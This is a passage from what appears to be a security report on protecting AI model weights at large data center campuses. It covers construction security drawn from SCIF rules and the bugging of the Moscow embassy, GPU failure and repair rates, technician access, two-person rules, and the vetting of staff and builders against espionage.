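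| Closing and finishing the walls | No separate rule | Workers with Top Secret clearances |
| Before use | Official approval | Official approval and a sweep for hidden devices |

The domestic rules don't require builders to have clearances. Identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections are only measures to consider, although the official can ask for more.

Abroad, the observers are trained in both surveillance and the building trades, so they can tell when a plumber is doing something unusual for the job. They even watch workers fill in trenches. Finishing work gets the strictest treatment, presumably because it is the last chance to see inside a wall.

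Staff can inspect some construction materials, such as precast concrete, with X-rays, ultrasound or metal detectors. Any material they can't inspect must travel in a tamper-evident container or with a courier who watches it around the clock. If the courier loses sight of it, it may not go into the SCIF.

Cleared staff can also pick ordinary building materials at random, so that a spy doesn't know which pieces will end up in the secure room. They may take at most 25% of the stock in high-threat countries, unless they can inspect every piece. The Center doesn't explain this limit, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. If a share *s* of the stock goes into the secure area and *k* pieces contain bugs, the chance that at least one bug gets in is about

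1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 25% of the materials are randomly selected for secure areas, one bugged piece has a 25% chance of getting in, and the chance that at least one of five gets in is 76%. For a campus that protects one hall in ten, the figures are 10% and 41%. But if every hall needs protection, all the materials go into secure areas and random selection no longer helps.

*ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the current version of these rules still applies but that a revision is coming, and that existing SCIFs may have to meet it. An AI company that only wants equivalent protection could ignore the revision, but it would be using rules that the government considers out of date.

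### The US embassy in Moscow

The best-known failure of construction security is the US embassy building in Moscow. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how each would build an embassy in the other's capital. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, Soviet builders would build the foundations and frame of the eight-story office building with Soviet materials. They would install its other systems under American supervision, with materials the Americans chose. The Americans would finish the interior of the top four floors themselves.

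This protected the last stage of construction on the most sensitive floors but left the Soviet Union to build the structure. Soviet factories cast concrete parts off site, where no American could watch, and the parts arrived with listening devices inside.

The bugging of the U.S. embassy building in Moscow first came to light in 1980, and the United States confirmed it in 1982 and 1983, according to the Congressional Record. Yet Soviet crews kept building until August 1985, when the Americans locked them out. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) reports that later inspections found the building, which was about 65% complete, "permeated" with eavesdropping devices.

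The State Department asked for $270 million to demolish everything above the basement and rebuild. It also considered three alternatives, including a secure annex elsewhere, with estimated costs of $222 million to $336 million. Security accounted for most of the $270 million, and GAO thought the total might be too low. For comparison, GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) put the original estimate for the entire embassy complex at $75 million to $100 million.

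Congress eventually provided $240 million. Starting in January 1997, a US contractor with Top Secret clearance took the building down to its sixth-floor slab and added four floors and a penthouse. The secure area was above the fifth floor. The building opened in May 2000, almost 15 years after the lockout.

Construction accounted for little of that delay. Around 1989, the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* estimated that a replacement would take up to 45 months, and demolition and rebuilding took about 40. Most of the other years were spent studying the building, choosing between options, and negotiating for the right to use American workers and materials.

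#### Lessons for a campus in the United States

The Soviet Union supplied the workers and the concrete for the US embassy in Moscow, and its agents could listen from the surrounding streets. A foreign service targeting a US campus would have to get its people into a contractor or supplier, and could probably tamper with only a few parts. Microphones would also be much less useful in a data hall, because the servers are loud and conversations there would not reveal the model weights. The embassy is a closer comparison for a campus abroad, where the host government may have a say in who builds it.

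Two lessons do apply at home. Trusted workers can't secure a room by finishing the inside of an untrusted structure. Owners may also be slow to stop work after they learn of a problem. The Americans let construction continue for about five years after the first warning, and a company waiting to fill a hall with accelerators would face much more pressure to continue.

### How AI campuses go up

Abilene had just over 1,000 construction workers in January 2025, according to a news article reposted by Advisor Perspectives (2025). By June 2026, workers had put in nearly 20 million hours, with "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date", according to Oracle's Matt Souders in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (2026). It is unclear whether 9,000 is the most workers on site at one time or the total who have worked there.

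Land clearing began about 108 weeks earlier. If each person worked 50 to 60 hours a week, 20 million hours is an average of 3,100 to 3,700 workers. The example campus's peak of 5,000 is therefore plausible, and the real peak at Abilene may have been higher.

These workers are employed by many companies. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the site and DPR Construction is a lead contractor, while smaller firms do jobs such as installing glass. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, an investigation for TIME (Chow, 2026), found that using many subcontractors spreads out responsibility for worker safety. Responsibility for security could easily become just as unclear unless the owner writes the same security rules into every contract.

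Owners may not have good central records of their construction workers. At Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, Oracle counted 2,105 construction workers at the end of June but couldn't match about 1,600 records to a ZIP code, according to Searchlight New Mexico. Oracle relied on voluntary self-reporting, so its contractors may know more. At a SCIF abroad, every construction worker without a clearance has to provide an address, a date of birth and usually fingerprints before starting work.

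Much of the equipment arrives preassembled. One truck driver told Chow he had delivered a concrete box full of electrical components to a second Stargate site in Abilene. He said the site was understaffed and the workers were in a hurry, though he is suing two contractors over an injury there. Prefabrication reduces the number of workers on site, but it moves part of the security problem to a factory that the campus owner doesn't control. The SCIF rules also cover prefabricated rooms and include a warning that manufacturers' claims of compliance may be inaccurate.

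#### Running halls beside unfinished ones

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows that construction and operation overlap. When Building 1 started running in September 2025, trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. Building 3 had only some of its chillers, and the main substation was unfinished. A year later, six of the eight buildings were running.

The overlap probably happens inside the buildings as well. The first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, but interior work on Building 1 was not due to finish until September. Installing racks early saves time, but it lets builders work near the accelerators for up to three months and makes a final search of the hall much harder.

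Fixing the walls later would be worse. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore warn in *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) that tenants can't use a SCIF during a major renovation and that retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding. On the example campus, a retrofit could shut down a hall whose construction and equipment cost about $4 billion.

### Three ways to cope

A company could control all its builders, secure only the last stage, or separate finished halls from the rest of the site.

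| Approach | People affected on the example campus | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control all labor | 5,000 at peak, perhaps 10,500 in total | Equipment from outside factories |
| Secure the last stage | About 400 at a time, or up to 2,500 under a broad definition | Devices already in the structure |
| Seal off finished halls | All remaining builders, who must stay outside | Anything left in the hall before it closes |

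#### Control all labor

The total number of workers matters more for vetting than the peak number, because most trades are on site for only part of the build. If a site averages 3,500 workers over two years and each stays eight months, about 10,500 people will work there. Some would finish their jobs before an investigator could complete a thorough check.

Money is a smaller problem. The NSA's $10 million for clearances and escorts at Fort Meade comes to about $13 per square foot. At that rate, the example campus would need $53 million, about 0.1% of its capital cost. Clearances and escorts would probably cost more per square foot on a rushed campus, since the NSA is taking more than four years to build something less than a fifth of the size.

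Finding the workers is harder. Epoch AI counts seven US Stargate sites, with construction running until about 2029. If each site needed 5,000 workers at the same time, they would need 35,000 in total. Full control makes more sense for a small facility like RAND's SIDC.

A company could still check everyone's identity, keep a central list of workers and search vehicles at the gate. These measures are cheap and would stop an impostor, but they would not stop an electrician recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

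#### Secure only the last stage

Ordinary crews could build the shell, and a vetted team could then close the walls and install the filters, alarms and protected cables. If each hall needs 200 vetted workers for four months and a new shell is ready every two months, two halls would be in this stage at once. The company would then need about 400 vetted workers, or 8% of the peak workforce.

That number depends heavily on what counts as the last stage. A data hall contains far more wiring and pipework than an office, and if vetted workers had to install all of it, they might make up half the workforce. A reasonable compromise is for vetted workers to do all the work that crosses or touches the secure barrier, while observers watch the rest.

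Moscow shows the weakness of this approach, so the company would also need to inspect a random sample of the concrete and steel. If it needs only one protected hall, it could build ten identical shells and choose one at random after they are finished. A spy would then have to bug all ten to be sure of bugging the right one. However, every shell would need suitable walls and pipe openings, which would cancel some of the savings from a small enclave.

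#### Seal off finished halls

The SCIF rules already require barriers between builders and working areas during renovations. On the example campus, a hall of 400,000 square feet might measure 300 by 125 meters, so a fence 50 meters from its walls would be 1.25 kilometers long. The halls would also need separate gates and roads. If the halls opened one at a time, the company would have to move the boundary nine times, and each move could cause camera and alarm failures like those that let intruders into Y-12.

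During construction, a hall also can't rely on its distance from the outer fence to reduce the shielding it needs. While the neighboring hall is being built, thousands of unvetted people can work 50 meters away, and one of them could hide a receiver in a toolbox. The first halls therefore need full shielding from the day protected weights arrive, even if less would be enough after construction ends.

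Sealing a hall doesn't remove anything the builders left inside, so it works best after a vetted crew has finished the hall and it has been thoroughly searched. The safest order is to complete the barrier, search the empty hall, lock out the builders, install the racks and only then load the weights. Abilene's early rack deliveries suggest that commercial projects don't follow this order. A company in a hurry could install the racks first and use them for less sensitive work, but it would have to search around them and check them for tampering before loading the weights.

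These measures do little to prevent sabotage of the shared power and cooling equipment, because builders need access to it until the last hall is finished. The company would instead have to rely on testing, supervised work and spare parts.

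## Hardware failures and technicians' access

Builders leave once a hall is finished, but repair technicians keep coming for as long as it runs. With 400,000 accelerators running around the clock, some will fail every day, and each repair brings people with tools to racks that may hold the model weights.

Published figures rarely show how often someone has to enter the hall to work on a failed part. Operators mostly report interruptions, the times when a training run stopped. Many interruptions come from software, and others come from a part that works again after a restart, so neither kind requires anyone to enter the hall.

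### Meta's Llama 3 run

The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, and the run stopped 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for work such as firmware upgrades, which can be installed remotely. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share of 419 |
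|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU memory | 91 | 21.7% |
| Other GPU faults | 29 | 6.9% |
| Software | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches, cables and cards | 42 | 10.0% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 14 | 3.3% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.7% |

Meta's table attributes 30.1% of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the table's counts add up to 419 while its percentages add up to only 95%. The error carries over to Meta's summary, which attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPUs. The counts give 268 interruptions, or 64%.

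If Meta had replaced a GPU after each of those 268, it would have been replacing about 11% of its GPUs a year. The real rate was probably lower, because a reset clears many GPU faults. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, but that count seems to cover only interventions to keep the training run going. Technicians may have removed many faulty servers later without affecting the run.

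### Newer clusters

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. This is about 40% lower than the Llama 3 run's rate of 3.8, calculated at eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation dropped from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth, partly because Meta had become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs.

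The number of interruptions in this job, 678, is a poor guide to the number of repairs. Meta traced 37 of them, all involving wrong numerical results, to seven servers, and rebooting usually fixed operating system crashes. If every fault in a GPU's memory, computing cores or temperature sensors had required a new GPU, the replacement rate would have been about 3% a year. Including faults in devices on the server's internal PCIe connections, which are storage drives as well as GPUs, raises that rate to about 5%.

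Scaling these numbers up is risky. For a 100,000-GPU cluster, Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes, but the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give one about every 50 minutes. The example campus would have roughly 320 interruptions a day at the first rate and 115 at the second.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, which are from the same Blackwell generation as the chips assumed for the example campus. The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, equivalent to 22 failures per 100 GPUs a year. Ten of the failures came with an Nvidia error code, and the listed remedy for each was to reset the GPU, reboot the server or restart the job, with no need to replace a part immediately.

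Faults also tend to cluster in a few servers. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of training. Some of those three were only slow, but replacing all three might have prevented more trouble than dozens of smaller repairs.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of data from Delta, a research cluster in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. When a section of GPU memory fails, the chip can switch to a spare section automatically, and Delta's staff replace the GPU only if this fails repeatedly. Memory on Delta was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas in Meta's later job memory was the biggest problem. A company therefore can't safely plan its stock of spare parts using failure data from someone else's cluster.

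Other published rates are higher but less clear. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. The example campus would have 33 to 82 failures a day if that rate is per eight-GPU server, or 260 to 660 if it is per GPU. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports an older case, in which the developers of the BLOOM model lost one or two GPUs a week out of 384, or 14–27% a year.

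### How many replacements a day

The number of accelerators that technicians have to replace is

replacements per day = accelerators × yearly replacement rate / 365

| Yearly rate | Replacements per day on the example campus | What the rate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | Resets clear most faults |
| 3% | 33 | Every GPU fault in Meta's 32,000-GPU job needs a new GPU |
| 5% | 55 | The same, plus every PCIe fault |
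| 11% | 121 | Every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run needs a new GPU |
| 22% | 241 | Every failure at Lablup needs a new GPU |

Five percent is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true rate could easily be half or double that. It would also fall over time. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that dealing with recurring faults cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. A new hall will therefore need far more visits in its first months than later. The operator can avoid much of the risk by running less sensitive work at first and loading the protected weights only after the early failures have passed.

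#### Cables, pumps and power supplies

Network faults are even harder to estimate. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that assumes each link between a server's network card and a switch lasts five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then lose its first link in under half an hour. At that rate, the example campus would lose about 220 links a day. But the five-year figure is only an assumption, and switches and cables interrupted the Llama 3 run far less often, at a rate equivalent to 16 interruptions a day on the example campus. Some failed links also recover on their own, and the network can send data around others.

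If network cards and other server parts are included, the Llama 3 figures imply about 25 faults a day. Cooling and power faults barely appear in such data, and system cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's later job. But when a backup pump or power supply takes over, the training run continues and someone still has to replace the broken one. Much of this equipment can stand outside the protected halls, but pumps, hoses and power supplies in the racks can't. Allowing for 20 repairs a day to these parts brings the daily total to about 100, or ten in each of the ten halls.

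### Leaving broken parts where they are

The simplest way to keep technicians out is to install more accelerators than the work requires and let software switch to a spare when one fails. Smaller clusters already do this. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training on 60 servers with four spares. Hardware trouble occurred almost every week, and each time a spare replaced the faulty server and training restarted from the latest checkpoint. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 working servers.

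Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity. On the example campus, that would be 20,000 to 80,000 accelerators. At $100,000 each, including their share of the buildings and equipment, they would cost $2 billion to $8 billion. A campus may need far fewer, because part of the extra capacity at Delta covers servers waiting for a reboot. One Delta server was out of use for 23 hours after an error that a reboot fixed. Cui and colleagues calculate that improving GPU availability from 99.5% to 99.9% would cut the extra capacity needed by three quarters.

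Software can also make repairs less urgent. In most large training runs, every GPU has to stop when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues split the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so only the group with the failure has to restart. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. They estimate useful training time would rise from 44% to 80%. The broken server can then wait for a technician, as long as a spare takes its place.

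#### One visit per quarter

If technicians enter each hall only once a quarter and 5% of accelerators fail each year, 1.25% will have failed by the end of the quarter. On average over the quarter, about 0.6% will be out of service, or 2,500 accelerators worth $250 million. To keep full capacity until the last day, the company would need 5,000 spares, worth $500 million.

That assumes a failed accelerator affects only itself. In practice, a fault can stop the other accelerators in the server, and a coolant leak can stop an entire rack. If each unit has *x* faults on average between visits and stops at the first one, the average share standing idle is

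1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ) / x

which is close to *x*/2 when faults are rare.

| Time between visits | Only the failed accelerator stops | Its server of 8 stops | Its rack of 72 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| One month | 0.2% | 1.6% | 14% |
| One quarter | 0.6% | 4.8% | 34% |
| One year | 2.5% | 18% | 73% |

The last column is a worst case, because few faults should take down a whole rack. Some machines also fail repeatedly, as at Lablup, so faults affect fewer racks than if they were spread evenly. But the table shows that, with quarterly visits, a campus would lose little computing capacity if the rack's design lets the other 71 accelerators keep working after one fails, and a ruinous amount if it doesn't. Failure data from clusters of separate four- or eight-GPU servers can't show which case is closer to the truth for a rack whose 72 accelerators work as one machine.

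Fixed visits don't reduce the amount of work either. At 100 jobs a day, more than 9,000 build up over a quarter. If each takes two technicians an hour and a half, finishing them all in one week would require almost 500 people working 56 hours each. Visiting the halls in turn would be better. A team of about 70 could spend one 40-hour week in each of the ten halls and finish within the quarter, leaving each hall closed for 12 weeks out of 13.

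Some repairs, such as fixing an active leak, can't wait that long. The operator would need a procedure for emergency visits, which a saboteur inside the company could exploit by causing a leak.

### Designing a site for few visitors

Comer and Young based their strict data center design, which they presented at MIT in March 2026, on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Designers using STPA identify which actions, by people or machines, could lead to the losses they want to prevent, and then set limits on those actions.

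Accepting delays and interruptions makes it much easier to keep people and deliveries to a minimum. If a service can stop for a day, most repairs can wait until the technicians' next visit, whereas a service that must never go down needs a technician available at any hour. Treating the data center as a kind of factory also helps, because a factory's owner can decide in advance what comes in, what goes out and who has to be there.

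Their slides give no failure rates, but a small site can more easily do without repair visits. An SIDC, RAND's secure facility for running finished models, might have 1,000 accelerators. If 5% failed each year, that would be about 50, or one a week. With 60 or 70 spares, the site could probably go a year without a visit to replace accelerators. Without such visits, the example campus would have 20,000 broken accelerators by the end of the year.

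A company training frontier models would also find the delays harder to accept. It could schedule pauses in a training run, but it needs to change software and hardware far more often than a facility that runs a fixed model. *TrainMover* (2024) points out that new training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and driver updates. Staff can install most of these remotely, but if an update goes wrong, someone may have to go to the machine.

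#### Finding the fault from outside

Better remote diagnosis would shorten the visits that remain. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a tool that locates faulty servers. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. A technician with that information can go straight to one rack instead of testing several.

Isolation makes this kind of diagnosis harder if it relies on outside firms. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four, and five organizations used shared monitoring data to find the cause. On a protected network with no outside connection, the storage supplier's engineers couldn't view live data from their own offices. The campus operator would have to send them approved extracts, escort them on site, or employ people with the same expertise.

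### Clearing memory and destroying parts

The operator can erase the model weights from a machine's memory and cut its power before anyone opens it. Even if every one of the 100 daily jobs took a rack of 72 accelerators out of use for two hours, an average of only 600 accelerators would be idle, or 0.15% of the campus. Clearing an entire hall for a week-long visit every quarter would take up far more capacity, a thirteenth of the campus's time for protected work, though the hall could still run less sensitive models.

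A broken machine may not respond to an erase command. Ordinary accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a short wait is enough to clear it, but storage drives keep their data. In Meta's later job, a firmware bug left some drives stuck in a read-only state, so nobody could have overwritten the data on them. The operator should therefore encrypt every drive from the start and physically destroy the ones that fail.

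Clearing the memory also doesn't stop a technician from leaving a device in the machine, so someone has to check for one before the weights are reloaded.

#### What leaves the building

If 5% of accelerators fail each year, technicians would remove about 20,000 from the racks annually. If the operator returns them to the manufacturer, dozens of boxes leave the protected area every day, and any of them could hide a drive. If hardware leaves only as shredded scrap, guards can treat any intact part on its way out as suspicious.

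Destroying failed parts could be the most expensive measure here. Manufacturers often want a failed part back before they replace it free of charge, so an operator that destroys it may have to buy the replacement. At an illustrative $40,000 per accelerator, buying 20,000 replacements a year would cost $800 million, more than ten times the highest estimate for 50 guard posts. A large customer could probably negotiate a cheaper arrangement. It might also keep the broken accelerators in a locked store on site until the model they were used for is no longer valuable.

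A returned accelerator may also still contain the secret key it uses for attestation. A state that extracted the key from a discarded chip might be able to impersonate that chip. The operator should revoke the identity of every accelerator it removes, including those it destroys. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no specific rules for maintenance or disposal, and companies are expected to take most such controls from existing high-security standards.

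#### What comes in

Replacement parts need checks too. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Inspecting 55 replacement accelerators a day at 20 minutes each would keep one station busy for about 18 hours a day. Inspecting the campus's original 400,000 at the same speed would take one station 15 years. The company could keep a stock of inspected spares in a locked room inside the protected area, so that nobody feels pressure to skip the check when a repair is urgent.

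### Robots

Using robots to replace servers would remove the need for both the technician and the escort. Robots have fetched tapes in large storage libraries for decades, but AI racks are harder to service because they have heavy trays, delicate fibers and hoses full of coolant. The operator would need racks designed for robots, with every part accessible from the front and connectors that join when a tray slides in, and would have to choose them long before the first failure.

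The SL5 draft's ban on cameras and wireless devices in Red Zones is another obstacle to using robots for repairs. A robot on a rail could use a cable instead of a wireless connection, but it would be difficult to build one that finds a loose fiber without a camera. The Task Force could exempt cameras whose images never leave the zone.

An attacker who hacked a robot could use it to carry a drive to the door or damage racks one after another. The robot would need the same limits as a technician, including a fixed list of permitted movements and a person who approves each job. People would still have to go in when the robot broke down.

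### Repairs in pairs

Two-person rules are workable at 100 repair jobs a day. The SL5 draft requires two people from the top vetting tier to be present in a Red Zone at all times. If that applies even when there is nothing to repair, the ten halls need 20 people on duty around the clock, or about 98 employees. Each hall has ten jobs a day of an hour and a half each, and the pair on duty can do all 15 hours of work themselves if both are trained technicians.

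At $300,000 per person, the same as the NNSA's yearly cost per guard, those 98 employees would cost about $29 million a year. Robots could save a company roughly that much on staff at most, so it would have to justify them mainly by the security they add.

One pair per hall leaves little margin, however. At the 11% replacement rate, each hall would have about 25 hours of repairs a day, more than one pair can do. A new hall could need several pairs in its first months. At SL5, RAND's 2024 list also requires someone to inspect every machine about once a week. In a hall with 560 racks, that means inspecting 80 racks a day, which would take about 13 hours at ten minutes each. That is nearly as long as the repairs, so the campus would need a second pair in every hall. Weekly inspections would also cancel most of the benefit of quarterly repair visits, since people would be walking through the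 halls every day.

Outside technicians are the weak point because each one needs a continuous escort, and an escort who doesn't understand the repair won't notice if the technician does something extra. IBM's experience suggests that such visits could be frequent. The company can reduce the problem by never repairing anything inside the hall. Two of its own staff replace the whole server tray with a spare, which should take less time than finding the bad part. The manufacturer's technician then works on the tray in a separate room, with the power off and the drives removed. The company needs to keep a stock of complete trays and inspect each tray again when it comes back from repair.

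If technicians work in pairs, a foreign intelligence service has to recruit two people instead of one. The NIST catalog that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating such duties to make collusion harder. But if the company assigned 98 people to pairs at random, and each worked about 225 shifts a year, any two of them would still work together about twice a year. A service that had recruited both could wait for that shift, so the company also needs to search people on their way out, including those it trusts most.

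## Vetting the people who enter

No background check can prove that someone isn't working for a foreign state, so a company has to search even its most trusted staff. But background checks can make a spy's job harder, and the usual benchmark for them is the US government's Top Secret clearance.

### What a Top Secret clearance involves

The security clearance process has three stages. First, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and criminal record, and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives. Finally, an adjudicator decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CIA applicants also take a lie-detector test, a former CIA executive writes in *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* (Homeland Security News Wire).

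The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five years or so. It now enrolls them in continuous vetting, which automatically checks records for new problems such as an arrest.

Agencies choose the level of vetting partly by how much damage someone in the job could do, according to the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. By that test, an electrician who closes up a shielded wall may need as much vetting as a researcher.

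A company's employees can get security clearances only if a federal agency sponsors them, usually because of a classified contract, and they normally have to be US citizens.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts most federal background investigations. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, it charges defense agencies $6,240 for a Top Secret investigation and decision (DCSA, 2025). Continuous vetting costs up to another $94.80 a year.

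Processing times are harder to pin down because the official figures cover different people and cases.

| Period | Average days | Who and what the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure, September 2026 | 243 | Contractors, all cases |
| October to December 2025 | 227 | Contractors, fastest 90% of cases |
| October to December 2025 | 205 | Whole government, fastest 90% |
| January to March 2026 | 148 | Whole government, fastest 90% |
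| Target | 75 | Whole government |

The contractor figures come from the news site ClearanceJobs and its earlier article *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The other figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and cover "high risk" cases, which include Top Secret clearances. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages differ from contractor averages because the government-wide ones include a very large number of military recruits, so an AI company should plan for 243 days.

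Even that may be optimistic, because much of the timeliness data published for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. GAO checked data from seven agencies and found that 86% of it was inaccurate, with a third off by at least 20%.

### Money or time

The example campus might have 700 operating staff: 243 guards to fill 50 posts, 196 technicians working as two pairs in each hall, and about 260 people for power, cooling, networks and management. The table uses the DCSA's price for each group the company might want to clear.

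| Group | People | Investigations and decisions | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted crew for the last stage of construction | 400 | $2.5 million | 0.006% |
| Operating staff | 700 | $4.4 million | 0.01% |
| All builders over two years | 10,500 | $66 million | 0.16% |

Waiting costs far more than the fee. If the company paid people $100,000 a year while they waited, a 243-day wait would cost about $67,000 per person, or $47 million for the operating staff. That is still small for a $40 billion project.

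Time is the harder limit on clearing construction workers. A worker who stays eight months, the average assumed for the example campus, would finish at about the time a clearance requested on the first day arrived. To clear workers before they start, the company would have to submit their names eight months ahead, when many subcontractors wouldn't yet know whom they would hire.

Paying for priority service, at $6,739 a case, would shorten the wait only a little, because the investigation takes just 97 of the 243 days and adjudication takes 126. Halving the investigation would still leave a wait of more than six months.

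The system would also struggle to clear workers for several campuses at once. Clearing every builder at 25 gigawatt-scale campuses would require about 260,000 investigations. The DCSA had 121,000 cases of all kinds pending in the spring quarter of 2026, or more than 152,000 according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

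Operating staff are much easier to vet, because the company can hire them while the halls are still being built. If 15% of them left each year, the company would need 105 new clearances a year and would have about 70 replacements waiting for clearance at any time. With a government sponsor, it could also hire people who already have clearances. The Department of War takes about two days to accept an existing clearance when someone moves within the department.

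#### Starting work before the checks are finished

About 80% of federal workers start work based on a preliminary determination, according to partial data from agencies. An official reviews the person's forms, fingerprints and a few quick record checks, then decides whether the person can start while the full investigation continues. This preliminary review takes about 24 days for high-risk positions.

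Such a check would suit someone who pours concrete far from the halls, but not someone who works alone beside a shielded wall, because an electrician recruited by a state attacker would probably pass if he had a clean record. Temporary access can also last longer than intended. Homeland Security News Wire, citing MS NOW, describes a White House aide who worked for more than a year before completing the normal process.

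### Five private sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 draft's five vetting tiers, called Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), for companies that can't get government clearances or can't wait for them.

| | SenL-1 | SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the employee and references |
| Rescreening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
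| Monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems |
| Obligations | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

The rescreening intervals come from the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*. They differ by only five months, so the top tier's extra protection comes mainly from deeper checks and closer monitoring. A company also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern.

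The top tier comes with limits on what one person can do alone. Besides requiring two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone, the draft requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights, at least one of them SenL-5. The company can enforce the approval rule by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone.

Private vetting would be affordable too. The DCSA charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant and $424 for an interview with a reference. At those prices, one applicant interview and six reference interviews would cost about $3,700. Repeating these interviews every 13 months for all 700 operating staff would cost about $2.4 million a year, even though many of the staff would not need SenL-5.

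The bigger weakness is that private companies lack information the government holds. The DCSA's price list includes a check of FBI investigation files for $24 and a check with the Treasury's financial crimes unit for $10, but a private company can't order either. It can find out about a conviction or a bankruptcy, but not that the FBI once investigated an applicant's contacts with a foreign intelligence officer. The Task Force acknowledges that its framework would benefit greatly from government information-sharing.

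### What a private employer may not do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants or staff lie-detector tests. It makes exceptions for some security firms that protect sites important to national security, and for employees reasonably suspected of involvement in a specific theft. A campus's guard contractor might therefore be allowed to test applicants for guard jobs, but the AI company couldn't routinely test its technicians. Federal agencies can test contractors' staff in some defense and intelligence work.

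State privacy and biometrics laws mostly regulate checks and monitoring rather than ban them. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans, and sets damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per person for violations. An Illinois campus that scanned all 10,500 builders at the gate without consent could owe $10.5 million to $52.5 million. Employers can make consent a condition of the job, so complying is mainly a matter of careful paperwork.

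California's laws may cause more trouble, because many AI researchers work there and the SL5 draft's rules also cover offices with access to the protected network. Employers there need written consent for many background investigations, and workers can ask to see the personal data a company holds about them. A spy might use such a request to learn what had raised suspicion. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists both states' laws as unresolved obstacles to monitoring.

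#### Staff who aren't US citizens

In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, says that an extremely high proportion of AI companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, and that some of them may be impossible to replace. Her figures are informal, and one is a rumor. She argues that US clearances are too slow for the industry and that companies should welcome foreign staff who can pass a new kind of vetting.

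The Task Force has not yet worked out what that vetting would involve. A private investigator can't easily check records in China or interview someone's former neighbors there. A loyal applicant may also have parents whom the Chinese government can threaten. That risk is hard to measure and unfair to hold against someone.

Companies can't solve the problem by hiring only citizens. Federal law generally forbids employers from rejecting refugees and most green-card holders for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. Rejecting people because of their national origin can also be illegal. Losing many of its best researchers could also harm a company as much as a theft would.

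### Spies who passed the checks

Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's vetting during the Second World War, and cleared insiders have continued to betray secrets since.

Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there for 16 years. Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994. A company that can't use polygraphs may therefore be giving up less protection than it seems.

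Better monitoring might have caught some spies earlier. Ames, who lived on a government salary, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, searched the FBI's case system for his own name to see if he was under suspicion. The system recorded the searches, but nobody acted on them.

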